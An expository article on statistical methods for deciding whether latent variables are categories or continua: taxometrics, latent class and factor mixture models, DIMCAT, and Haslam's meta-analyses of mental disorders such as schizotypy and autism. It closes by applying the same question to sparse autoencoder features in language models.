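Unlike taxometrics, latent class analysis can find three or more groups, but it can also divide a continuum into classes. Splitting the matched continuum at the midpoint of F leaves correlations of .27 within each half, while the model assumes there are none. In a large enough sample, a third class will therefore improve the fit, and then perhaps a fourth, each covering a shorter stretch of the continuum. Lubke and Neale, in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, warn that researchers who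 fit only latent class models may extract too many classes for this reason. Researchers who fit only factor models can extract too many factors from a population that contains groups.

A factor mixture model allows for both classes and continua. In its simplest form:

indicator score = constant + loading × F + error

F has its own mean and variance in each class. With one class, the model is an ordinary factor model. With several classes and no variation in F within them, it is a latent class model. If F also varies within the classes, the model describes groups whose members differ by degree, as in the fourth row of the table. Masyn (2010) presents the models along this "dimensional–categorical spectrum" as special cases of one general factor mixture model.

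Lubke and Neale fitted such models to simulated data and found that comparing their fit usually identified the correct type of latent variable. Success depended on how far apart the classes were and how many people each contained. In *Distinguishing between latent classes and continuous factors with categorical outcomes*, Lubke and Neale (2008) report that 75 people per class were enough to choose the correct model in more than 95% of comparisons in the earlier simulation when the classes were widely separated, but 200 per class were needed when they were closer together. They call these results a best-case scenario because the data were continuous and met all the models' assumptions.

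### How skewed scores create extra classes

Factor mixture models for continuous scores usually assume that scores are normally distributed within each class. If the scores are skewed, adding a class can let the model fit the skew.

The skewed continuum from the earlier example, with a skewness of about 1.1 and no groups, shows how this happens. When a single normal curve is fitted to one of its indicators in a sample of 600, the −2 × log-likelihood term is about 113 points worse than it would be for the true curve. Adding a second normal curve requires three more parameters (its size, mean and SD), which add a penalty of 19 points to the BIC. But using a narrow curve for most people and a wider curve with a higher mean for the rest recovers most of the 113 points. The two-class model therefore has a much better BIC, and its smaller class looks just like a taxon of severely ill people.

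Taxometric procedures do not assume any particular distribution, and comparison data allow for skew. This is probably their main advantage for symptom scales. Researchers who prefer a mixture model can reduce the problem of skew by modeling the original answers as ordered categories instead of treating their total as normally distributed.

In *Does nature have joints worth carving*, Lubke and Miller (2014) review taxometrics and two families of mixture models, and explain that, whichever method researchers use, the results depend on features such as how common the symptoms are and whether the sample comes from a clinic or the general population. For example, if every item asks about a severe symptom, nearly everyone in a community sample will answer no to all of them. The items then reveal almost no differences among most of the sample, and the few people who answer yes may seem to be a separate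 group.

### DIMCAT, and a test on rating scales

In *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) replace the choice between a category and a dimension with two questions: whether members of the same category differ from one another on the latent variable, and whether the categories differ only in amount or also in kind. Under their framework, DIMCAT, a structure is fully category-like if members of each category are alike and the categories differ in kind, and fully dimension-like if members vary and the categories differ only in amount.

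DIMCAT uses item response models, which predict the answer to each question from a person's latent position. In the version for rating scales, the log odds that a person will choose a given answer or a higher one are:

discrimination × (person's position − item location + answer threshold + category difference)

The item location determines how readily people endorse the item. If only the last term differs between categories, one category has more of the same attribute. If the item locations differ, the categories have different patterns of symptoms. For instance, one group of depressed people might sleep and eat too little while another sleeps and eats too much, even though both report equally many symptoms. The discriminations can also differ, in which case an item may be more relevant to severity in one category than in the other.

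In the simulation comparing DIMCAT with MAXCOV, MAMBAC and L-Mode, Hidegkuti and De Boeck first generated answers to an 11-item questionnaire with four response options. They created 20 data sets for each of 12 structures. Each data set had 400 people, with 200 in each group if there were groups. The structures varied in whether the groups differed in average level, whether members of the same group differed on the latent variable, and whether the groups' item locations were the same, unrelated or reversed.

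For MAXCOV and MAMBAC, they used the sum of the remaining items as the input indicator and counted a decision as correct if the CCFI pointed to the right structure. For L-Mode, they did not yet have a working CCFI, so they checked whether the base rate estimates from the two humps differed by less than .10. For DIMCAT, they compared six models by AIC and BIC. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for six of the structures, using the BIC for DIMCAT.

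| True structure | MAXCOV | MAMBAC | L-Mode | DIMCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Identical members, different levels | 84 | 100 | 26 | 100 |
| Varied members, different levels | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical members, reversed patterns | 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Varied members, reversed patterns | 25 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Varied members, different levels and unrelated patterns | 6 | 6 | 38 | 100 |

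Across all ten structures with groups, the average was 25% for MAXCOV, 23% for MAMBAC, 63% for L-Mode and 90% for DIMCAT. L-Mode's graphs were more useful than this figure suggests, because they showed clear humps for eight of the ten structures, including in the second row of the table, where the base rate rule usually failed.

The reversed patterns explain many of the failures of MAXCOV and MAMBAC. Both groups have the same average total score, so sorting people by the total does not separate them. L-Mode can still work because factor analysis can give some items positive loadings and others negative. But a standard taxometric study would not include such items, since researchers choose indicators on which the taxon scores higher. Hidegkuti and De Boeck acknowledge that completely reversed patterns are extreme.

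The items were also weak by taxometric standards, which usually require groups to be at least 1.25 SD apart on each item. On the scale underlying the answers, the groups with different levels were about 1.1 SD apart when members of a group were identical and about 1.0 SD apart when they varied. The results are a good reason not to run MAXCOV or MAMBAC on single questionnaire items of this quality, but they do not show how the procedures would perform with stronger combined scales.

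All four methods failed when the groups differed in level and members varied within each group. As in the fourth row of the earlier table, the two latent distributions were 2 SD apart and merged into a single hump. When Hidegkuti and De Boeck doubled the distance, DIMCAT identified the groups in all 20 data sets, and L-Mode's two base rate estimates differed by .04 on average instead of .72.

A second study analyzed Meehl and Yonce's artificial data, with four continuous, normally distributed indicators, sample sizes of 100 to 600 and base rates of .10 to .50. MAXCOV and MAMBAC did much better here. With the CCFI, MAXCOV correctly identified groups in 84% to 100% of samples, depending on the conditions, and continua in 72% to 100%. The ranges for MAMBAC were 96% to 100% and 67% to 100%. DIMCAT with the BIC was correct in at least 96% of samples of either kind. An older rule, that base rate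 estimates with an SD below .10 indicate a taxon, did badly. It wrongly indicated a continuum whenever the two groups were equal in size.

DIMCAT had an advantage in both studies because the models it compared included the one that had generated the data. Data from a real questionnaire may not fit any of those models. Hidegkuti and De Boeck recommend further tests with skewed indicators and stronger correlations within groups.

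### MAXEIG against factor mixtures

In *Latent class detection and class assignment*, Lubke and Tueller (2010) compared factor mixture models with MAXEIG and a related taxometric technique for assigning people to groups. They simulated two classes of equal or unequal size, with high or low separation. Within the classes, the indicators depended on either one or two factors. With two factors, some indicators could depend on both, and the factors could correlate positively or negatively. Lubke and Tueller also fitted some mixture models with the wrong factor structure, so the comparison included cases where researchers choose the wrong model.

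The factor mixture models were generally better at detecting the two classes and at assigning people to them. This is plausible, because they can estimate correlations within a class that MAXEIG treats as nuisance covariance. However, every data set contained two classes, so a method that always reported two classes would have had a perfect detection score. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more likely to find classes that don't exist.

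The choice between methods depends mostly on which assumptions a researcher can defend.

| Method | Main assumptions | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxometric procedures | At most two groups, with strong indicators and little correlation inside them | One conjectured taxon and skewed, graded scores |
| Latent class analysis | Independent indicators inside each class | Several possible types and yes-or-no symptoms |
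| Factor mixture models | A correct model of the scores inside each class, often with normal distributions | Groups whose members differ in severity, and large samples |
| DIMCAT | A suitable item response model | Single questionnaires and groups that may have different symptom patterns |

If a taxometric analysis and a mixture model disagree, their assumptions may explain why. When scores are skewed and the taxometric result is dimensional, but a normal mixture model finds two classes, this suggests that the skew created the second class. When the taxometric curves are flat but a mixture model that lets severity vary within classes finds two classes, nuisance covariance may have hidden a taxon, especially if the scores are close to normal.

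### What a taxon shows about causes

Even when every method supports two groups, it is not obvious what the groups are. The psychologist Thomas Widiger argued in 2001 that a taxonic result shows that observed features cohere but does not show that a specific cause produced them. The threshold example supports him, because in it a continuously varying cause produces the same scores as two groups would. So does the stronger network, where people cluster into those with few symptoms and those with many, without a common cause.

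Meehl hoped to find something more than coherence, such as the inherited liability to schizophrenia that he called schizotypy, but he did not claim that statistics alone could establish it. The University of Minnesota quotes him as writing in 1999 that "no statistic is self-interpreting" and that taxometrics is no exception. He appealed to the total evidence rule, which says that a conclusion must take account of all the relevant evidence. For schizotypy, this would include whether the taxon runs in families in the proportions expected from single-gene inheritance.

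Widiger and Meehl disagree less than it may seem, because Widiger's point limits what researchers can conclude from a taxometric analysis alone, and Meehl accepted such a limit. Finding a taxon still helps researchers search for causes, because it counts against purely additive explanations and lets them identify people to compare in genetic or longitudinal studies.

In *Kinds versus continua*, Borsboom and colleagues (2016) argue that kinds and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities, and that under network and dynamical models a construct may be continuous for some people and categorical for others. In the ten-symptom example, a person whose symptoms are weakly connected would move gradually between mild and severe states. Someone with strongly connected symptoms would have very few or very many symptoms most of the time and switch suddenly between the two states.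 A survey that measures each person once combines both groups in a single curve. Measuring the same people repeatedly could show who changes gradually and who changes in jumps.

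## What taxometric studies of mental disorders have found

Most taxometric findings now indicate that mental disorders are dimensional, but twenty years ago the evidence seemed more evenly divided. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, led reviews of this research in 2003, 2012 and 2020. Each review gave a different list of probable taxa, and none of the disorders on the 2003 list was on the 2020 list.

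### The 2003 and 2012 reviews

In *Categorical versus dimensional models of mental disorder*, Haslam (2003) reviewed all the published taxometric studies of mental disorders and found well-replicated support for some categories and some dimensions. The studies favored categories for melancholia (a severe form of depression), eating disorders, pathological dissociation, and schizotypal and antisocial personality disorders. They tended to favor dimensions for general depression, generalized anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, and borderline personality disorder. Most researchers at the time judged their curves by eye, since the comparison curve fit index (CCFI) did not yet exist.

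The second review, *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011; in print 2012), was much larger, covering 311 findings from 177 articles with 533,377 participants. The original researchers had reported a taxon in 38.9% of the findings, but taxa were much less common in recent studies, methodologically stronger studies, and studies that used simulated comparison data.

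Using a regression model, Haslam, Holland and Kuppens estimated that researchers would have found taxa 14.0% of the time without these methodological problems. They did not reanalyze the original data, so they could not tell which of the reported taxa were false. They considered the evidence for taxa promising only for schizotypy, substance use disorders and autism. Eating disorders and antisocial personality disorder, both on the 2003 list, no longer had persuasive support as taxa.

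### The 2020 meta-analysis

In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) extended the search to January 1, 2020. They looked for peer-reviewed articles that applied at least one standard taxometric procedure to real data, and added 102 to the earlier 177. The 279 articles contained 502 findings, each a conclusion about one construct in one sample.

The meta-analysis itself covers the 317 findings, from 183 articles, for which a CCFI was available. With this index, Haslam and colleagues could average how strongly the results favored each structure, instead of only counting conclusions. For each finding, they used the mean CCFI across procedures. Their statistical model allowed for similarity among findings from the same article.

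The estimated average CCFI was .40 (95% confidence interval .37 to .42). Of the 317 findings, 75.7% were below .45 and therefore dimensional, 16.7% above .55 and therefore taxonic, and 7.6% in between. The taxonic share is close to the 14.0% estimated in the 2012 review, but the two figures are not independent because the 2020 analysis includes the older CCFI findings.

The narrow confidence interval applies only to the average, and individual results varied widely even after allowing for sampling error. The variation that Haslam and colleagues estimated between articles and between findings implies that about 95% of the underlying CCFIs lie between .13 and .74. A minority of the constructs could therefore be real taxa even though the average is on the dimensional side.

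The average also depends on what researchers chose to study. Anxiety disorders, normal personality, and personality disorders other than schizotypy account for 131 of the 317 findings, and only 2 of those 131 are taxonic. Of the other 186, 27% are taxonic.

### Results for different kinds of disorder

Haslam and colleagues sorted the findings into 17 domains. The table shows the 11 domains of mental disorder, with normal personality for comparison.

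| Domain | Findings with a CCFI | Taxonic | Mean CCFI | Findings without a CCFI | Taxonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood disorders | 25 | 5 | .392 | 23 | 9 |
| Anxiety disorders | 44 | 1 | .334 | 27 | 14 |
| Eating disorders | 12 | 5 | .496 | 17 | 12 |
| Substance use disorders | 19 | 8 | .493 | 0 | – |
| Other externalizing disorders | 15 | 4 | .420 | 0 | – |
| Schizotypy | 11 | 1 | .392 | 33 | 29 |
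| Other personality disorders | 35 | 1 | .299 | 8 | 5 |
| Childhood disorders | 15 | 6 | .504 | 9 | 1 |
| Psychotic disorders | 9 | 1 | .406 | 2 | 1 |
| Somatoform disorders | 6 | 0 | .332 | 1 | 0 |
| Other mental disorders | 7 | 3 | .504 | 4 | 4 |
| Normal personality | 52 | 0 | .338 | 28 | 7 |

The evidence for dimensions is strongest for mood disorders, anxiety disorders and personality disorders other than schizotypy. In these domains, the whole confidence interval lies below .50. Haslam and colleagues see little value in further taxometric studies of these disorders. A later study, *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, fits this pattern, since callous-unemotional traits are closely related to psychopathy.

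No domain clearly supported taxa, but the results for several were inconclusive. Eating disorders, substance use disorders and childhood disorders all had averages close to .50. Such an average can come from ambiguous results or from a mix of dimensional and taxonic ones. The childhood average, for example, combines attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which looks dimensional in most studies, with autism, which usually looks taxonic.

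The meta-analysis gives little support to many psychologists' assumption that normal personality varies by degree but mental disorders are distinct conditions. The average CCFI was .42 for mental disorders (95% confidence interval .39 to .46) and .36 for normal variation (.31 to .42), which included personality, sexuality, gender, response styles and other individual differences. Both averages are on the dimensional side, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = .070).

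In the raw counts, 35 of 198 findings on mental disorders were taxonic (18%), compared with 11 of 106 findings on normal variation (10%). These data are compatible with no difference and also with a modest one. Haslam and colleagues' conclusion that disorders are "no more likely" to produce taxonic findings is therefore somewhat stronger than their test supports.

The seventeenth domain was miscellaneous and included biological sex, handedness and several medical conditions. Of its 13 findings with a CCFI, 7 were taxonic. Biological sex was among the replicated taxa, so the index detects groups in real data when there is good independent reason to expect them.

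### With and without comparison data

Of the 185 findings without a CCFI, 57.8% were taxonic, compared with 16.7% of the 317 findings with one. Haslam and colleagues report that, after they controlled for domain, studies with the index were 4.88 times more likely to produce dimensional findings. The published abstract uses the same wording, but 4.88 cannot be a ratio of probabilities. Excluding ambiguous findings, 82% of the findings with a CCFI were dimensional. If that were 4.88 times the rate without a CCFI, the rate without one would be 17%, but it was at least 33%.

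The figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds. The odds of a dimensional finding are the number of dimensional findings for each taxonic one. With the index, there were 240 dimensional and 53 taxonic findings, so the odds were 4.5. Without it, there were 53 dimensional and 107 taxonic findings, according to the article's text, so the odds were 0.5. The raw odds ratio is therefore about 9.

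Controlling for domain reduces this ratio, partly because so many of the older studies are on schizotypy. The published regression coefficient is −1.763, which corresponds to an odds ratio of e^1.763, or 5.8. The reported 4.88 is probably the increase relative to the original odds, which would be 5.8 − 1, or 4.8, apart from a small discrepancy. An odds ratio of 5.8 would raise a dimensional rate of 33% to about 74%, slightly more than double.

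The article's counts are also inconsistent. Its table lists 185 findings without a CCFI, 107 of them taxonic, which leaves 78 dimensional findings, but the text reports 53. If 78 is correct, 42% of the findings without the index are dimensional, and the raw odds ratio is about 6. The difference between the two sets of studies is large with either number.

Haslam and colleagues conclude that studies without the CCFI are strongly biased toward finding taxa. This is plausible, because skewed scores can look like a small taxon and simulations have shown no comparable bias in the CCFI. But they compared different studies, mostly from different periods. Since 93.6% of taxometric articles published since 2010 used the CCFI, newer samples and measures may account for part of the difference in findings. Reanalyses of the same data, like the one that disputed Beach and Amir's depression taxon, are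 better evidence about the CCFI itself.

Studies of childhood disorders show how much the choice of topic can affect the results. Taxonic findings were more common in the studies that used the CCFI (6 of 15) than in those that did not (1 of 9). In Toffalini and colleagues' review of neurodevelopmental conditions, four of the five studies that did not use the CCFI were about ADHD or language impairment, and all four found dimensions.

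### The schizotypy reversal

Schizotypy, the proposed liability to schizophrenia that led Meehl to develop taxometrics, shows the largest change. A taxon was supported by 29 of the 33 findings without a CCFI, but by 1 of the 11 with one.

A change from 88% to 9% is far too large to be due to chance. Skewed scores are a likely explanation. Questionnaires on schizotypy ask about magical thinking and strange perceptions, which most people rarely experience, so a few respondents score much higher than the rest. This skew can make the curve climb at its right-hand end, which researchers expecting Meehl's 10% taxon would have taken as confirmation.

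Haslam and colleagues consider it prudent to treat schizotypy as dimensional. Their CCFI estimate for schizotypy is .40, but it is based on only 11 findings, and the confidence interval runs from .27 to .54. The estimate for other personality disorders is lower and more precise, at .30 (.25 to .36). The evidence therefore no longer supports a schizotypy taxon, but the evidence for a continuum is still weaker than it is for other personality disorders.

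The reversal also leaves part of Meehl's theory untested, because he expected most schizotypes to appear healthy. If questionnaires separate them from everyone else by much less than 1.25 standard deviations, taxometric procedures could easily miss them. A dimensional result shows that schizotypal experiences vary by degree, but it is weaker evidence about their genetic causes.

### The remaining candidates

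The 53 taxonic findings with a CCFI are too many for random error alone to explain. If all 317 findings came from a continuum, the error rates found in simulation tests of the index would produce only two to six false taxa. The others must reflect real taxa, pseudotaxa created by sampling or measurement, or data much less favorable than the simulated samples.

To find the most plausible taxa, Haslam and colleagues looked for constructs whose taxonic findings outnumbered the dimensional ones and came from at least two research groups. Thirteen constructs had more than one taxonic finding. Of these, depression and subtypes of autism did not qualify because they had more dimensional findings, and nicotine addiction, sexual orientation, religious fundamentalism and alcohol dependence did not qualify because no separate group had replicated the taxonic result.

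Seven candidates remained:

- alcohol use disorder
- intermittent explosive disorder, which involves repeated outbursts of anger
- problem gambling
- autism
- suicide risk
- pedophilia
- biological sex

The evidence for these candidates is thin. All except pedophilia and biological sex had only one replication, and pedophilia had four taxonic findings and three dimensional ones. Suicide risk would be removed from the list if a dimensional finding on suicidal thoughts counted against it. The distinction between alcohol use disorder and alcohol dependence is also doubtful, because one passage of the article uses "alcohol dependence" for both the candidate and the construct that failed the test.

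Haslam and colleagues noticed that most of the candidates involve a particular behavior or preference, and several involve addiction or something like it. They speculate that learning may gradually turn differences of degree into distinct groups. Meehl had suggested in 1992 that some taxa arise from the environment rather than from a gene or a disease. Network models offer a possible mechanism. If gambling leads to debt, and debt leads to more gambling, people may end up with either very few problems or a great many.

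Evidence on video games does not fit this idea well. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* applied MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode, with simulated comparison data, to surveys of German adolescents and found a continuum. Internet gaming disorder resembles problem gambling in many respects, so if addictions generally form taxa, it should have formed one too. Cannabis dependence also looked dimensional in Denson and Earleywine's study. Only some addictions may form taxa, or distinct groups may develop after adolescence.

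### Autism

Autism has more taxonic evidence than any other widely studied mental disorder, but the way researchers assembled their samples may explain much of it.

*The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* (2016) analyzed questionnaire answers from 1,139 adults and found a taxon. The data were good by the usual standards. According to Toffalini and colleagues, the four indicators had validities of 1.29 to 2.33, little skew, and within-group correlations of at most .28. Recruitment is the weak point, because participants came from several sources and some recruitment targeted people with a diagnosis. The study also measured autistic traits, not diagnosed autism.

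In *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* (2023), Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues, including Haslam, combined data from seven samples of people aged 1.5 to 22. The samples included people with autism, people with other neurodevelopmental disorders, and controls with neither.

They were concerned that clinicians who compare each child with a typical case of autism might create a pseudotaxon, so their main measure was eye tracking, which recorded where participants looked, and for how long, when shown 44 stimuli. They also used clinicians' observations and two parent questionnaires, and built ten sets of indicators from these sources. Nine of the ten had a mean CCFI above .55. The table shows six of the ten sets.

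| Indicators | People | Diagnosed with autism | Mean CCFI | Estimated size of taxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking, fitted to diagnosis | 512 | 48% | .627 | 43% |
| Eye tracking, fitted to trait scores | 512 | 48% | .518 | 46% |
| Clinicians' observations, three sums | 8,144 | 80% | .633 | 56% |
| Parent ratings, original subscales | 16,755 | 60% | .714 | 54% |
| Parent ratings, subscales from factor analysis | 16,755 | 60% | .745 | 84% |
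| Parent ratings, subscales from research criteria | 16,755 | 60% | .745 | 37% |

Frazier and colleagues concluded that autism is a category that corresponds closely to the clinical diagnosis. The agreement across such different measures is impressive, especially since many indicators had low validity or high correlations within groups, both of which can hide a taxon. But three of the nine supportive values were between .553 and .563, so only six of the ten sets would support a taxon under the wider ambiguous band of .40 to .60.

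The link with diagnosis is also weaker than their conclusion suggests. The last three rows of the table come from the same people and the same questionnaire, yet the estimated taxon ranges from 37% to 84% of the sample, depending on how the researchers grouped the items. Base rate estimates are often inaccurate even for real taxa, so this spread does not rule out a category, but it makes it hard to know who would belong to one. A separate two-class latent class analysis matched the diagnosis for 68% to 86% of people.

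Some of the eye-tracking indicators are partly circular. To build the main set, Frazier and colleagues used the gaze data to predict each person's diagnosis and then treated the predictions as indicators. This favors whatever distinguishes diagnosed people from the rest. When they predicted continuous trait scores instead, the mean CCFI fell from .627 to .518. In a second pair of sets, however, the choice of what to predict made almost no difference (.563 and .558), and unprocessed gaze measures also favored a taxon. Circularity is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

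Sampling is a more serious problem. Between 45% and 81% of the people in these data sets had an autism diagnosis, far more than in the general population. Toffalini and colleagues simulated how such samples can affect taxometric results when the underlying trait is continuous. They generated three indicators of a single normally distributed trait and assumed that the highest 1% of people receive a diagnosis. They then combined 1,000 people from the general population with 1,000 diagnosed people.

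The simulated population contained no groups, but over 1,000 repetitions the median CCFI was .88 and the lowest was .80. The false taxon looked more convincing than the taxon in any of Frazier and colleagues' data sets. When the simulation drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median fell to .47, with 95% of values between .40 and .58. Ordinary sampling removed the false taxon but often left the result ambiguous. Toffalini and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to the indicators' high correlations within the groups.

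Frazier and colleagues had anticipated this criticism. They argued that merging samples was unlikely to have created the category because they had included people with other neurodevelopmental disorders, who could fill the gap between autistic participants and controls. This group made up only 10% of the sample for the main parent questionnaire. It made up 33% for the other questionnaire, and the mean CCFI was still .651, so the argument is reasonable for those data, though nobody knows how completely the group fills the gap.

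Across the neurodevelopmental conditions they reviewed, Toffalini and colleagues found taxonic results in 20 of 31 analyses with clear or suspected merging of samples, compared with 8 of 54 without it. All four studies of autism as a disorder involved some merging and reported a taxon. In their view, the only relatively unbiased evidence for an autism taxon comes from a secondary analysis of children who had an autistic sibling but were not autistic themselves. Because none of these children had the diagnosis, a taxon among them would not confirm the clinical boundary.

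The 2020 meta-analysis, by contrast, found no overall difference in CCFI between merged samples and others. That comparison covered many constructs and any combination of two distinct samples, even those that may have overlapped in severity. It does not rule out a large effect of merging when half or more of the sample comes from a small extreme of the population.

Merging samples does not always produce a taxon. One study of ADHD combined clinical and non-clinical participants and still found a continuum. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* studied children with autism or ADHD, and Toffalini and colleagues list its results as dimensional for ADHD and mostly taxonic for autism. Either autism is more like a category than ADHD, or the autism samples had a wider gap between diagnosed children and everyone else.

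Genetic research does not settle whether autism is a category or a dimension. Twin studies have found that many of the same genes influence autistic traits in the general population and diagnosed autism, which fits a continuum. But a few autistic people carry rare genetic variants with large effects, and these people might form a distinct group within clinical samples. No study in Toffalini and colleagues' review tested whether they account for the taxonic results.

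### Could the studies have missed rare disorders?

Researchers might also make the opposite error and report a continuum because too few people in their sample had the disorder. If a disorder affects 1% of the population, a community sample of 965 people, the median size across all 502 findings, would include about ten people who have it, and the usual minimum is 50.

Haslam and colleagues give four reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Taxometric researchers know how many people they need to detect a small taxon. Samples have grown since the 2012 review, but dimensional findings have become more common. Larger samples had slightly lower CCFIs, although the relationship was not statistically significant. For mental disorders, the average CCFI was .410 in community samples and .401 in clinical samples, where the disorders are far more common.

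The comparison of clinical and community samples is the most informative of these replies. If low base rates were hiding taxa, clinical samples should have had noticeably higher CCFIs. But the two sets of studies covered different disorders, and a clinical sample can also hide a taxon if nearly everyone in it has the disorder. The other replies are weaker. Researchers may know the requirements without meeting them, and sample sizes grew while the CCFI was replacing visual judgment, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

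Studies that change the base rate for a single disorder are a better test, and Toffalini and colleagues describe two kinds. In studies of language impairment, samples of about 600 children contained fewer than 60 probable cases. When a researcher relaxed the criteria to include about 100 cases, the result was still dimensional. One ADHD study used a clinic sample in which about 72% of people had the diagnosis, and its result was also dimensional. Rarity is therefore unlikely to explain the ADHD results, but it remains a concern for any uncommon disorder studied only in community samples.

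### Dimensional diagnosis and HiTOP

In 2017, a group of researchers proposed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which replaces separate diagnoses with dimensions at several levels. Specific syndromes form broader factors such as fear and distress, and these factors form still broader spectra such as detachment and antagonism. A clinician using it would describe how severe a person's problems are on each dimension instead of deciding which disorders the person has.

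Taxometric results support HiTOP's assumption that these differences are continuous. Researchers derive such hierarchies mainly from correlations between symptoms, which cannot test that assumption. However, taxometric results do not show that HiTOP has the right dimensions or arranges them correctly, because a dimensional CCFI is compatible with many hierarchies.

The support is strong for personality disorders and anxiety but less clear for externalizing disorders, which include substance use, gambling and aggression. Their average CCFI was .49, with a confidence interval of .42 to .55. If alcohol use disorder or problem gambling proved to be a taxon, a purely dimensional system would need an exception for it.

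Haslam and colleagues regard their results as strong support for dimensional diagnosis, but they do not think latent structure should be the only consideration in choosing a diagnostic system. Clinicians still have to decide whom to treat. According to Toffalini and colleagues, the difficulties that ADHD causes in daily life increase steadily with symptom severity, so they do not provide a natural threshold for treatment either.

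## The assumption in dictionary learning that features are separate directions

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks, like those who study mental disorders, must decide whether something they cannot observe directly comes in separate pieces or varies continuously. Dictionary learning, the most common tool for studying the inside of networks, describes the data as separate pieces in either case, as cluster analysis does.

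### Activation vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, the list has 3,584 numbers, so each vector is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space called the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that the model can add to a vector in larger or smaller amounts.

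The individual numbers in a language model's activation vectors are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Dictionary learning tries to recover these directions by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, the dictionary. Researchers mostly do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on the activation vectors.

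He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. The first part of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths:

strengths = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how far x points in a particular way, b_enc shifts the result up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

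reconstruction = W_dec × strengths + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. A direction together with its strength is an SAE latent, which is active on a token if its strength is above zero. Training adjusts the matrices and shifts to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = squared distance between x and the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths

The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalizes activity, so that most strengths are zero for any one token, and λ sets the size of this penalty. Some versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest strengths. A JumpReLU SAE sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero and is trained with a penalty for each active latent. He et al. trained JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 models with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions, aiming for 80 or 160 active directions at a time.

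The results are often easy to interpret. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) list early examples such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers" in *Position*, a paper on what SAEs are good for. Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make its chatbot, Claude, mention the bridge in every response.

### A finite list, whatever the data are

The researcher chooses the dictionary size before training. A sparse autoencoder with a dictionary size of 16,000 returns 16,000 directions, though some may never become active. It would return the same number even if the activation vectors lay along a smooth curve with no natural divisions. Because the method always returns separate directions, its output cannot confirm that features are separate directions.

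Dictionary learning can divide a continuum into separate directions, just as cluster analysis and latent class analysis can divide one into separate classes. A low reconstruction error shows that the directions can describe the data, but not that the model's own features are separate.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions, although *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the name covers a family of hypotheses. The idea raises at least two questions that need separate answers.

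One question is whether a feature is on or off or varies by degree. This is the closer match to the choice between a taxon and a dimension. Peng and colleagues define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a concept, which suggests two groups of tokens. But every SAE latent also has an activation strength, which might carry information. For example, a latent for anger might be more active on a furious letter than on an irritated one.

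The other question is whether a concept corresponds to one direction or to a feature manifold, a curve or surface that passes through several directions. Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other, as these possible examples show.

| | One direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values | Whether the text is in Arabic | The seven days of the week, arranged in a circle |
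| Varying by degree | The size of a number | The time of year, arranged in a circle |

A continuously varying strength is therefore no evidence for a manifold, and a circular arrangement is no evidence that the concept itself varies continuously.

The zeros in an SAE's output are poor evidence that a feature is a category rather than a dimension, because the encoder creates them. Suppose one latent's values before thresholding follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A JumpReLU threshold of 2 turns 97.7% of the values into exactly zero and leaves the rest above 2, with nothing in between. The output then has two well-separated groups of tokens, even though the original values were continuous. Leaving mild cases out of a clinical sample creates the same kind of artificial gap.

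### Covering a circle with directions

To illustrate the second question, suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1 in a plane, with January next to December. An SAE has n evenly spaced directions for covering the circle and can use only one at a time, at any strength.

If a point is at an angle θ from the nearest direction, the best strength is cos θ, and the squared error that remains is sin²θ. Averaging this over the whole circle gives:

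mean squared error = ½ − (n ÷ 4π) × sin(2π ÷ n)

The table gives the error as a percentage of the squared length of the vectors. The last column is the cosine of the angle between neighboring directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Directions | Mean squared error | Part of the year each covers | Similarity of neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 91 days | 0 |
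| 7 | 6.4% | 52 days | .62 |
| 14 | 1.7% | 26 days | .90 |
| 28 | 0.4% | 13 days | .97 |

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error to about a quarter, so training a larger dictionary always yields more "features", and each looks meaningful. With seven directions, one might be active only from early April to late May, and a researcher would reasonably label it "spring". With 28, early and late April would have separate entries. None of these boundaries exists in the circle. Turning all seven directions by the same angle would give the same error, so a second training run could return seven different periods.

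A code with only four directions, east, north, west and south, can represent every point on the circle exactly if two may be active at once. The point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of east plus 0.50 of north, and every other point is a similar sum of two neighboring directions. The four directions are a coordinate system and have no meaning as parts of the year. Each axis needs two of them because strengths cannot be negative.

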